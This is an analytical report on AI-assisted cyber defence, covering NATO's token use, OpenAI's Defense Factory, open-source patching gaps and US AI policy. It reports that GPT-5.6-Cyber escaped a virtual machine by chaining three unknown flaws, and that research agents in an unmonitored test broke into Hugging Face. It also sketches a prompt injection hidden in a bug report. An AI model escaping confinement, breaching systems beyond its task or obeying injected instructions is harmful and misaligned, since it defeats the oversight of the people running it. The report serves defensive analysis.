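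### NATO's 300 billion tokens

NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts their use at up to 300 billion tokens a month, the largest usage figure OpenAI has published. A token is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the period for this figure.

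The number counts text going into the model as well as text coming out, and an agent usually sends much of the same material back at every step, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. An agent that has 100,000 tokens of code and notes and takes 50 steps to examine a program would use 5 million input tokens, though it would have read only 100,000 tokens of different text. At that rate, NATO's busiest month would amount to about 60,000 examinations. A less efficient agent that took 100 steps would use twice as many tokens without finding anything more.

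NATO is still working out what it gets for its tokens. Dylan Browne, who runs the agency, expects that studying how it uses them will help it control costs and "evaluate competing solutions" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). That is a healthy attitude in a large customer, and it suggests that NATO hasn't committed to OpenAI permanently.

European agencies have provided better evidence by reporting flaws that were found and fixed. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four have fixes. CERT Polska, the Polish incident response team, used the models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS, which runs on network equipment. CERT Polska's researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real devices. MikroTik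 then released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

The Polish case comes closest to showing that access prevented harm. If criminals were already carrying out those attacks, every operator who installed the fix became safer immediately. But the case doesn't show how many installed it, or whether the researchers would have found the flaws a month later without AI.

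ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles incidents for EU institutions, also tested several companies' models on 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. This matters to small teams because false alarms waste the time of the few people who can write a patch. OpenAI has not given a separate rate for its own models, and the rate could differ for reports the maintainers have not yet assessed. The review covered source code rather than running applications, according to a report cited in Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), so it would not have found a factory password left on a server.

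### Testing for fewer intrusions

The program's ultimate goal is fewer or shorter break-ins, and none of these figures measures that. By September, OpenAI had given 2,000 organizations and workspaces permission to use the models. NATO's token use shows that a large customer uses them heavily, and the European results show that such use can lead to repairs. An organization could do well on all of these measures and still suffer as many intrusions as before if attackers mostly got in through stolen passwords.

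The MS-ISAC pilot is a good opportunity to test whether access to restricted models reduces intrusions. Thousands of organizations belong to the center, and only some can join the pilot first. If the center chose the first group by lottery from those that wanted to take part, it could compare their intrusions after a year with those of organizations still waiting. Without a lottery, the most motivated and best-run organizations would probably join first, and they would have had fewer intrusions anyway.

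The groups would have to be large. Suppose one organization in ten suffers a serious intrusion each year and Daybreak halves that rate. With 100 organizations in each group, the expected number of intrusions in a year would be about ten among those waiting and five among those with access, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 in each group, the expected numbers would be about 100 and 50, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

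A small pilot could still measure how long each organization takes to install an important patch, since this can be measured whether or not the organization is attacked. The days-exposed calculation suggests that shortening this time would also bring most of the possible gain. If an intrusion does occur, MS-ISAC could record how long the intruder stayed.

Measuring results in Ukraine would be important but harder. OpenAI opened Daybreak to the country in September to protect civilian infrastructure, according to Stan (2026), in *Ukraine is already on the front line*, and the national response team, CERT-UA, had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. A lower number in 2027 might mean that the defenses had improved, but it might equally mean that Russia had changed its plans. Better detection could also raise the number even as the defenses got stronger.

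### Stolen accounts and insiders

Trusted accounts are a target for theft because they get fewer refusals and let the thief act under someone else's good reputation. To protect them, OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, a device that they plug into or hold near their computer when logging in. OpenAI first gave existing users until 1 September to comply, then extended the deadline to 1 October.

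The key holds a secret number that never leaves it. When the user logs in, the website sends a fresh challenge and the key produces an answer that only this secret could produce. The answer is also tied to the website's address, so if the hospital's tester falls for a fake login page, the thief gets an answer that doesn't work on the real one. OpenAI also lets users keep passkeys, similar login secrets that can be stored on a phone or in a password manager, as long as they have at least one physical key. A passkey is only as safe as where it is kept, so a second physical key is the more cautious choice for the other login method.

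A physical key protects well against fake login pages but much less against malware on the tester's own computer, which can wait until the tester has logged in. A legitimate user who loses all their keys but has a recovery code must wait 48 hours to get back in. That delay matters because CrowdStrike has seen attackers exploit published flaws within 24 hours. Registering a second key beforehand avoids the delay.

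Organizations join through a separate process, so the rule on hardware keys for individuals does not automatically cover their staff. The hospital can limit Daybreak to a few named people, and it should probably require hardware keys for them even if OpenAI doesn't. Otherwise, an attacker might find that the easiest way into the more powerful tier is to steal a junior administrator's password.

A login device cannot stop an insider from misusing the model under their own name. A dishonest technician at an approved bank could use it to plan a theft from another bank, and the first few requests would look like normal work. Monitoring may detect the misuse when the target's name or network address appears. The technician also takes a greater risk than an anonymous criminal, because the bank and OpenAI can both trace the requests to a person. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that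 its checks will not prevent all misuse, and claims only that they meaningfully reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards.

To be useful, vetting has to cause attackers more delay and trouble than it causes honest defenders, and that is a fair standard for the program. It doesn't have to be perfect, because an attacker who fails to get in can still use an open-weight model a few months behind. OpenAI could help people judge the program by publishing figures such as how many applicants it rejects and how many approved accounts it later closes for abuse.

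### Security contractors as a way in

Delivering models through contractors creates a different weakness. A company that manages security for fifty hospitals normally has software that lets its staff control the hospitals' computers remotely. Anyone who takes over that software can reach all fifty hospitals. TechInformed cites a report by the security company Guardz, which found that abuse of such tools was the largest threat campaign on the computers it monitored, accounting for 26% of detections. Microsoft has also described attackers who disguise malware as ordinary workplace apps to install these tools.

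Strong AI would make a break-in at the contractor worse. An intruder who also gained the contractor's Daybreak access would have a model that refuses few requests and permission to work inside fifty networks. OpenAI would be less likely to notice the misuse through its monitoring, because the contractor had said it would be testing hospitals.

Small hospitals already depend on contractors and would do so without any offer from OpenAI. Denying a contractor better tools would leave the remote-control software in place and make the hospitals' defenses worse. The sensible response is to limit what an intruder can reach through one break-in. The contractor could keep a separate login for each hospital and let an agent into a network only during an agreed test. Each hospital should keep its own copy of the log so that an intruder can't erase the only record.

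These precautions take work, and contractors compete on price. OpenAI, unlike a hospital, is in a good position to check them, because it can make them a condition of joining its partner program. A government that pays for contractors' services could also require the precautions in its contracts.

### OpenAI's interest in the remedy

OpenAI warns governments about AI-enabled attacks and sells a defense against them. In late July and afterwards, while details of the Hugging Face break-in were still coming out, it met with power companies about grid security. Mak reports that Altman offered OpenAI's cyber services as one solution. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* that the company would release a security product along with the model, just as it had long paired ChatGPT with its GPT models.

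OpenAI counts its $1 billion gift at prices it sets itself, so the gift probably costs the company less than that. The gift also makes commercial sense, because a utility that spends six months building its security routines around Daybreak will find it inconvenient to leave. Software companies have offered free first months for decades for this reason.

OpenAI's help can still be useful even though the company has a commercial interest in providing it, and the flaws in MikroTik's software were real regardless of who profited from finding them. Anthropic and the security companies have similar interests, so excluding every interested party would exclude nearly everyone with a strong model. Commercial interest is a reason to look for results measured by someone else, such as those the Polish team confirmed.

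OpenAI's control over who may use GPT-6 Cyber deserves more attention than its prices, because some applicants sell products that compete with Daybreak. Participants so far include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which gives little cause for suspicion. But a smaller competitor that failed the review would have no way to find out why. Such programs will need published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company if governments come to depend on them, as the open letter asks.

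Instead of paying for Daybreak, a government could give a hospital a security grant that isn't tied to one supplier. The hospital could spend it with OpenAI or a competitor, on running an open-weight model on its own machines, or on a technician's salary. Large buyers can already compare suppliers, as NATO intends to. A hospital with a few technicians can't run its own trial of several models, so a public body would have to compare them and publish the results.

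## Using AI to find and fix software flaws

Access to a strong model improves security only when someone turns its findings into installed fixes. OpenAI's most detailed attempt at this is the Defense Factory, an automated system it runs on its own software. Agents do most of the work through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while people set limits and review important changes. OpenAI reports that Cloudflare, Google and the financial company Ramp are exploring the same approach. The Defense Factory is a good example of the modernized defense that OpenAI wants governments to support, but it suits companies that write their own software much better than it suits hospitals that buy theirs.

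### A missing check goes through the Defense Factory

Suppose the firm that makes the hospital's booking software builds such a system while the missing check is still in its code. The agents first make an inventory by comparing cloud records, settings and ownership lists, then linking each page the public can reach to its code and the team responsible. Without this inventory, the firm might never search a forgotten appointments page for flaws. OpenAI began repairs before its inventory was complete and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

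An agent finds the missing check by reading the code along with the firm's security policy and a threat model, which describes who might attack and what they would want. The finding joins reports from other scanners and from outsiders, and agents rank these and merge duplicates. At OpenAI, the agents' severity labels were too broad and changed with the wording of their instructions, so reviewers recorded the priority they would have chosen and why. OpenAI also stopped sending findings to its engineering teams until the agents got better at recognizing duplicates, which made up 37% of the total.

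The flaw is only suspected at this point, because another part of the system might check who is allowed to see an appointment. To confirm it, an agent starts a private copy of the booking system, creates two invented patients, logs in as one and requests the other's appointment. If the record appears, the flaw is real. OpenAI doesn't count reading the code as confirmation. OpenAI's system then discards the copy so that nothing left over from one test can affect the next. Setting up these copies slowed OpenAI down, because some tests failed only because a component was missing, and staff had to learn to tell these apart from tests that had found no flaw.

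Agents eventually reproduced 19.5% of findings, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%. In a batch of 1,000 findings at all these rates, about 370 would be duplicates and 195 would be reproduced, leaving at least 435 that were neither. Engineers would find only one or two false alarms among the 195, which is a very good result. But some of the 435 could be real flaws that the agents failed to reproduce in the private copy, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many.

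An agent next works out which team should fix the flaw, and people handle unclear cases. After OpenAI gave agents better records, 90.6% of these assignments were accepted. An agent then writes the patch, which might be only two lines long. It repeats the earlier test, which should no longer return the stranger's record, and checks that ordinary bookings still work. In OpenAI's own effort, agents generated all the patches.

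An engineer reviews the patch and the evidence before release. In this example, the engineer might notice that the two new lines lock out the ward clerk, who needs to see everyone's appointments. An agent without information about the clerk's role would have marked the patch as successful. OpenAI requires human review for consequential changes, and whether a change is consequential shouldn't depend on the patch's length.

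After approval, OpenAI adds the patch to its main code and installs it on its servers. OpenAI found that some fixes had reached the code but not every server. It now retests deployed fixes and posts a comment when a fix works. It has kept automatic reopening of failed cases turned off, because a slow installation can look like a failed fix.

OpenAI controls both its code and its servers, so it can fix a flaw and install the patch itself. A hospital that runs booking software on its own machines might get a better patch sooner, but its technicians would still need time to install it.

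OpenAI has published neither the total number of flaws nor the average time to fix one, so its percentages don't establish how much faster it has become at fixing flaws. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a briefing for other companies, recommends measuring this, along with human effort and whether repairs break anything. It also cites Ramp, which fixed about 100 issues in six days by having agents find and patch them and people review the changes. The result is impressive for a single company, but a short campaign probably starts with a backlog of easy problems.

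### How OpenAI secures its own systems

The Factory grew out of an internal "code red," in which OpenAI put more than 250 people to work across more than 100 service areas. The effort took precedence over everything except critical business operations. Few organizations, and certainly no hospital, could set aside that much other work.

Brockman describes a wider strategy with four pillars in his August essay:

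- **Code:** Codex checks changes and helps developers fix flaws before release. Brockman calls it an "anti-goal" to produce more findings that people then have to validate.
- **Infrastructure:** AI sorts almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. Some alerts can trigger limited automatic responses, but people make the decisions with the greatest impact.
- **Attack paths:** Models continuously look for routes that an attacker could take, such as an account with too many permissions.
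- **Fundamentals:** OpenAI isolates its networks, limits each account's access and tries to ensure that several independent controls would have to fail before a catastrophe.

The last of these depends on the controls being independent. If three independent controls each fail once in a hundred attempts, all three should fail together only once in a million. But if one administrator's password can switch off all three, anyone who steals it can disable them all. The shared service through which agents got out in July was a weakness of this kind. OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced permanent access rights.

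On 2 November, OpenAI announced it was preparing another security sprint. This time, researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will work alongside OpenAI's own staff, using the company's models to challenge its defenses. Adding outsiders is sensible because people who built a system tend to share the assumptions behind it.

OpenAI also raised its bug bounties, its rewards for independent researchers who report flaws. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI pays extra for good reports, particularly those that reliably demonstrate the flaw, which makes sense now that anyone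 can produce a plausible but worthless report in minutes.

The bounties also test the Factory, since any serious flaw that an outsider reports is one that OpenAI's agents missed or hadn't yet fixed. A yearly count of these flaws would be better evidence of the Factory's value than its false-positive rate, provided that OpenAI adjusted for the extra researchers the higher rewards attract.

### More flaws found than fixed

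The gap between finding and fixing flaws is easiest for outsiders to measure in open-source software, where much of the repair work is public. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of flaws it has found with Claude and reported to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the dashboard's figures for May.

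OpenAI's counterpart is Patch the Planet, which it launched in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers on the project use OpenAI's models to find flaws, then check the findings and help write the patches. Trail of Bits publishes a running tally for 72 codebases.

| Program | Flaws reported | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
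| Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, running tally | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |

Anthropic's share of fixed flaws doubled in under six months. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of these had been reported recently, so some delay is normal. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches.

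In the Trail of Bits figures, maintainers had accepted 472 of the 679 patches written, about 70%, and the other 207 were still open. Another 1,376 reported issues had no patch. So maintainers seem quite willing to accept a good patch, and the larger shortage is of people to prepare one. A company that wants to help should send patches with its reports.

The security company VulnCheck is much more critical of Anthropic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, of which only 217, or 0.6%, are marked as fixed. This comparison is too harsh because most of the 37,966 are probably "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic's own count of fixes is also nearly three times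 Garrity's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, finds that only part of the criticism is justified, and adds that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Garrity has a stronger point about false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner. If a volunteer has five hours a week and each report takes an hour to check, 34 reports take almost seven weeks, and more than half of that time goes to reports that are rejected. Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that models which detect nearly every real bug have also reported plausible flaws in code that was already correct.

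OpenAI acknowledged in its June announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), that its models also produce many false positives. Trail of Bits engineers therefore review every security issue by hand before a maintainer sees it. Several maintainers have praised the results. One said other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model, meaning what the software is supposed to protect against. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, but this one fits the curl case well. This review is hard to automate because much of a project's security model may exist only in its maintainers' heads.

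*Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The team that handles vulnerability records for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October so that its members could rest. No emergency came up during the break. September was still the team's busiest month on record, with 34 vulnerabilities published in little more than two weeks. Breaks are a reasonable way to keep volunteers, but the security of critical infrastructure shouldn't depend on attackers being inactive during them.

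In August, researchers at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. Another security firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. In its *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October, OpenAI says it led a two-month response, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes.

Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, sets out the procedure that OpenAI drew from this experience:

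1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, using frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, get early warning.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Maintainers inform a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. Maintainers release the patch, and responders help people install it.

Maintainers decide who hears about the flaw and when. Each early warning lets another organization prepare, but also adds a chance of a leak. If every organization had a 1% chance of leaking it, telling ten would create about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling fifty about 40%. AI makes leaks more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build working exploits from public clues, so secrecy now protects users less.

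Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the PHP group's effort to keep the flaws secret until patches were available broke down at the last moment. Companies rushed to patch on 21 October, the day OpenAI published the blueprint, and many sites had gone offline in advance to be safe. Defenders still had two months to prepare, which they wouldn't have had if criminals had found the flaws first.

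Some installations run old versions of packages that no longer get security updates, and OpenAI has asked for advice on fixing them. Old equipment is often a harder problem. Suppose a hospital has a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and the nearest alternative is fifty miles away. An AI agent might find ten flaws in the scanner's software in a morning, but the hospital couldn't fix any of them. The list would still help technicians decide which connections to cut first, but the permanent fix is a new scanner, which costs far more than the search.

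OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or manage but have lost administrative access to. This could let them patch a web server whose password nobody remembers. On a medical scanner, it might interrupt an examination, so a rule permitting it would need to exclude equipment that can harm people when it stops.

Patches sometimes break services even on modern systems. OpenAI had to reverse 0.53% of its fixes, a figure that excludes any damage nobody noticed. That rate is low, but OpenAI had private copies of its systems for testing and engineers who knew them. The hospital has neither for most of its software, and a faulty patch there could force staff to take bookings on paper for a morning.

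Finding flaws faster helps when the software's maker can deliver the fix quickly. During safety tests in the spring, OpenAI staff used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate working exploits. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, and nobody successfully attacked the browser there. The patch apparently disabled several exploits that other people had already prepared.

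### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Preventing flaws is another way to narrow the gap. On 22 October, the day after the blueprint came out, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

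An ordinary test tries particular inputs, while a proof covers every input within stated limits. Even a ten-byte input has about 1.2 × 10^24 possible values (256^10), and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 38 million years to try them all. A proof makes this unnecessary because it is derived from the code itself. A separate program, the proof checker, then verifies each step, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. Such proofs used to require a great deal of expert labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

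One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an openly published design. It shows that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the space meant for its data, and attackers often use such errors to take control of a machine.

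The proof doesn't cover longer inputs, programs that do several things at once, or programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't. It also covers only memory errors. The missing check in the hospital's booking system isn't a memory error, so the system could be proven memory-safe and still show patients each other's appointments.

To rule that out, somebody would have to state the right property, such as "patients can open only their own appointments", and remember to include the exception for the ward clerk. The proof checker can confirm that the code meets the statement, but not that the statement is what the hospital needs. Proofs are therefore most useful for shared components with clear requirements. The drop in cost is important for these components because one proof can benefit every program that uses the component in the way the proof assumes.

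### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defense, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker needs to know, for example, whether a certain flaw has an exploit and how to avoid detection. Agents are well suited to such questions because they can keep trying until something works.

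"Political" here means getting people to agree. Somebody at the hospital has to decide whether the booking desk can close for an hour, who pays for the overtime and who takes the blame if the patch fails. A faster agent doesn't settle these questions. The hospital's agent also can't safely experiment on live systems as an attacker's agent can, because a crash that matters little to the attacker could close the booking desk.

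OpenAI's sprint supports the argument. OpenAI had excellent models and full access to its own code, but it still needed an order from its leadership to make other work wait, and people to find the right owner for unclear cases. The maxim goes too far, though, because reproducing a flaw and testing a patch are technical problems that agents handle well. Chismon accepts that defenders can do a lot with agents. The practical lesson is to make the human decisions in advance, for instance by agreeing that technicians may close the booking page for thirty minutes without asking anyone.

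The NCSC also has more ambitious plans. Computer Weekly reports that it envisages "red" agents, which look for weaknesses, working with "blue" agents, which defend against them, possibly without human intervention. This is compatible with Chismon's argument only if somebody has already decided what the blue agents may shut down. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the centre's advice includes limiting agents' access, sandboxing them, recording what they do and planning for failures.

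### The hijacked tool at Binance

Attackers also have reason to steal an AI agent that can repair a system. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

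The AI tool involved in the theft belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, attackers' access to better models would explain little of the theft. The theft is a warning to defenders about the tools they install themselves. Security agents deserve particular care because they often need to read code, logs and settings across a whole company.

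One common way to hijack an agent is to hide instructions in something it reads. A thief could send the booking-software firm a bug report containing a sentence that tells the agent to mark every similar report as a duplicate. If the agent followed this instruction, the missing check would disappear from the list of flaws to fix. A worse instruction might make the agent copy a password into a public comment. The firm can't block reports from strangers because the agent has to read them to do its job.

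A Defense Factory has some protection against this. When OpenAI gave its agents more work, it did not automatically let them change more, and agents need approval before they add entries to the issue tracker. The booking-software firm could go further by letting one agent read outside reports without access to passwords or live systems, while a second agent tests only the specific claim the first passes on. A hidden instruction could still fool the first agent, but the thief would gain much less.

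Isolation also helps, but defenders shouldn't assume it will hold. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer like those companies use to confine agents. The model escaped three times, and the third time it found three unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working exploit. A firm that uses such a model to test its booking system should therefore keep the test machines separate from patients' records and monitor those machines from a system the agent can't reach.

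## The government bodies and rules the blueprint depends on

A law requiring the booking-software firm to isolate its agents would need a public body to define adequate isolation and inspect the firm. In June, in part I of the series, OpenAI described the institutions it wants and proposed a leading role for CAISI. The US government has meanwhile built a mostly voluntary system that gives CAISI a much smaller role.

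### What part I asks of developers

In part I, OpenAI says it wants Congress to use three state laws as the starting point for national rules on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It calls this "reverse federalism", because the states work out the rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally. Developers would have to test their models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or escape from human control, and publish how they deal with those risks. They would also have to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff.

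Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision reading for the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that each developer would be paying its own auditor and that hardly anyone is qualified to do the work yet. Khan suggests that Congress consider using government staff instead, since there are only about five frontier labs. That seems better for now, because private auditors make more sense when an agency has hundreds of companies to check, and government staff could more easily use classified information about attackers.

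Developers could redact their published reports to protect security and trade secrets. The audit wouldn't catch an unjustified redaction, because it would test whether the company follows the rules and its own safety framework, not whether the report is complete. To fix this, Khan proposes that companies file the unredacted reports confidentially with a regulator.

OpenAI's June wording on incidents has a serious gap because it limits the reporting duty to critical safety incidents involving deployed models. Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the agents that took part were running in an internal test. A company in OpenAI's position could have argued fairly easily that it had nothing to report.

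OpenAI has since asked for more. In September, Lehane called for prompt written notice to affected organizations when a model under development or evaluation bypasses their security without authorization and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would clearly cover Hugging Face, but it might not cover the two outside accounts that agents read but did not alter in July.

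Definitions like this can take years to settle. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and Khan wrote in June 2026 that it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan also notes that the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens to it after publication. The October proposal could partly close this gap, because an inference provider that hosts such a model can see how it is used, but nobody would report on a copy that criminals run themselves.

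Whistleblower protection is one of the easiest parts to legislate because Congress can copy existing laws, including California's. But it depends on terms that OpenAI leaves undefined. In late May, the agents were exchanging notes on a message board but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. If an engineer had reported the board to a regulator then, the engineer's protection might have depended on whether a court considered the exchange of notes a "severe risk".

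### CAISI's evaluation before release

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, with its own legal authority, competitive pay, and access to classified computers and intelligence. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

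The law would also set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan thinks the plan's soundness depends mainly on this rule, because the requirement would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest.

This could happen even to a fairly well-staffed agency. Suppose, hypothetically, that an evaluation takes one team 30 days, the deadline is also 30 days, and CAISI has three teams. It could complete about 36 evaluations a year, enough to cover five labs that each release six models a year. But if all five labs submitted a model in the same week, CAISI would finish only three evaluations on time, and the labs could release the other two models before anyone had started to evaluate them.

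Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Another 30 days would be enough for all five models in the example. Customers would wait longer for two of them, but OpenAI's plan already lets developers share models with trusted testers during the review.

Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days after OpenAI's paper. According to Khan, it would resemble the testing regime of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, and the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests. OpenAI's version has the advantage of not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. But publishing a warning doesn't prevent a catastrophe, and liability applies only after the damage is done.

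In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the formal power to block a model's release may matter less than it seems. He expects that if the results were alarming enough, the government would act even without specific authority and the major labs would cooperate. This is plausible when a result is clear, but much less reassuring when it is borderline, because a company under commercial pressure could publish its disagreement and release the model anyway.

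Neither version would have prevented the July break-in, because the agents broke in during a test, before any release decision. A less prominent proposal in OpenAI's June plan fits that case better. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above a certain level of capability, covering their security, their monitoring and the powerful models they use internally. An assessor in June might have asked why nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym runs.

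OpenAI asks for "sufficient funding" for CAISI without naming a sum. Khan infers a figure of roughly $100 million a year from a draft House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Computing would probably not be the main expense, since running a model costs much less than training one. CAISI would have more difficulty hiring people whom the labs also want. If half the money went to specialists at $500,000 a year each, CAISI could employ a hundred. That might be enough for evaluations alone, but OpenAI also wants CAISI to set standards, certify assessors, work with other countries and give grants.

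Many of those specialists would come from the labs and might later return to them. Khan therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before such moves, but OpenAI proposes neither.

CAISI would also need tests whose results people can compare. OpenAI prioritizes measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, but there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the labs and other partners. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and wants CAISI, as the public body, to publish its methods and have the final say on them.

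The same problem exists for hacking, which already has plenty of tests. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with a grading program that lacked one of the checks described in the public paper, so another lab's scores on the same tasks might not be comparable. An agency that relied on the labs' own measurements would have to check such details for every test.

### When federal law would replace state law

OpenAI wants the federal framework, once in place, to override, or "preempt," state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on matters such as protecting young people and the environment. A single set of rules would save companies from reconciling several, and it would protect people in states that have no such law.

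California's law has been in force since January 2026, but CAISI's methods and the certified assessors would take years to develop. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before the federal system was ready, the country could have neither system working in the meantime.

Mowshowitz thinks the June paper is better than he expected and would seriously consider a deal along its lines. But he worries that Congress would weaken state laws that are already compromises, then treat the problem as solved and never return to it. He also thinks fines in the millions would be far too small, and even billion-dollar fines alone would probably not be enough. He adds that a federal administration might enforce the law selectively, or not at all.

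Careful drafting could deal with some of this. Congress could delay preemption until CAISI has published its methods and completed a certain number of evaluations, and could limit it to state rules that the federal law replaces. Weak enforcement is harder to prevent, but it might help to let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as they already can for children's online privacy. California's lawsuit over the July break-in suggests that at least one would use the power.

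OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't gone through a recognized safety evaluation, a change the government could make without waiting for Congress. Khan calls this one of the more enforceable ideas in the paper because the government controls its own purchases. The proposal still depends on having a recognized evaluation, and a list of approved systems would favor the few labs that got onto it first. OpenAI, which now has a government-wide sales agreement, would presumably be among them.

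### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is dated 2 June, the same day as OpenAI's paper. Khan puts the order a day before the paper, perhaps because OpenAI announced the paper on 3 June. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

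The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order expressly doesn't authorize a licensing requirement.

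The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government secrets, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and requires only that the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, be among those consulted. The president gave this central decision to an intelligence agency on the same day that OpenAI proposed making CAISI, a civilian body, the main federal institution for frontier AI.

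The NSA knows a great deal about how skilled attackers work, which is a good reason to involve it. But a company can't easily dispute a threshold based on a test it may not be able to see. Mowshowitz, who like OpenAI favors CAISI, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that a classified process is more likely to become a licensing system in practice.

The review framework, like the benchmark, was secret. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish it, in a letter posted by ARI (2026), but it was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders therefore didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's restricted cyber model in the spring.

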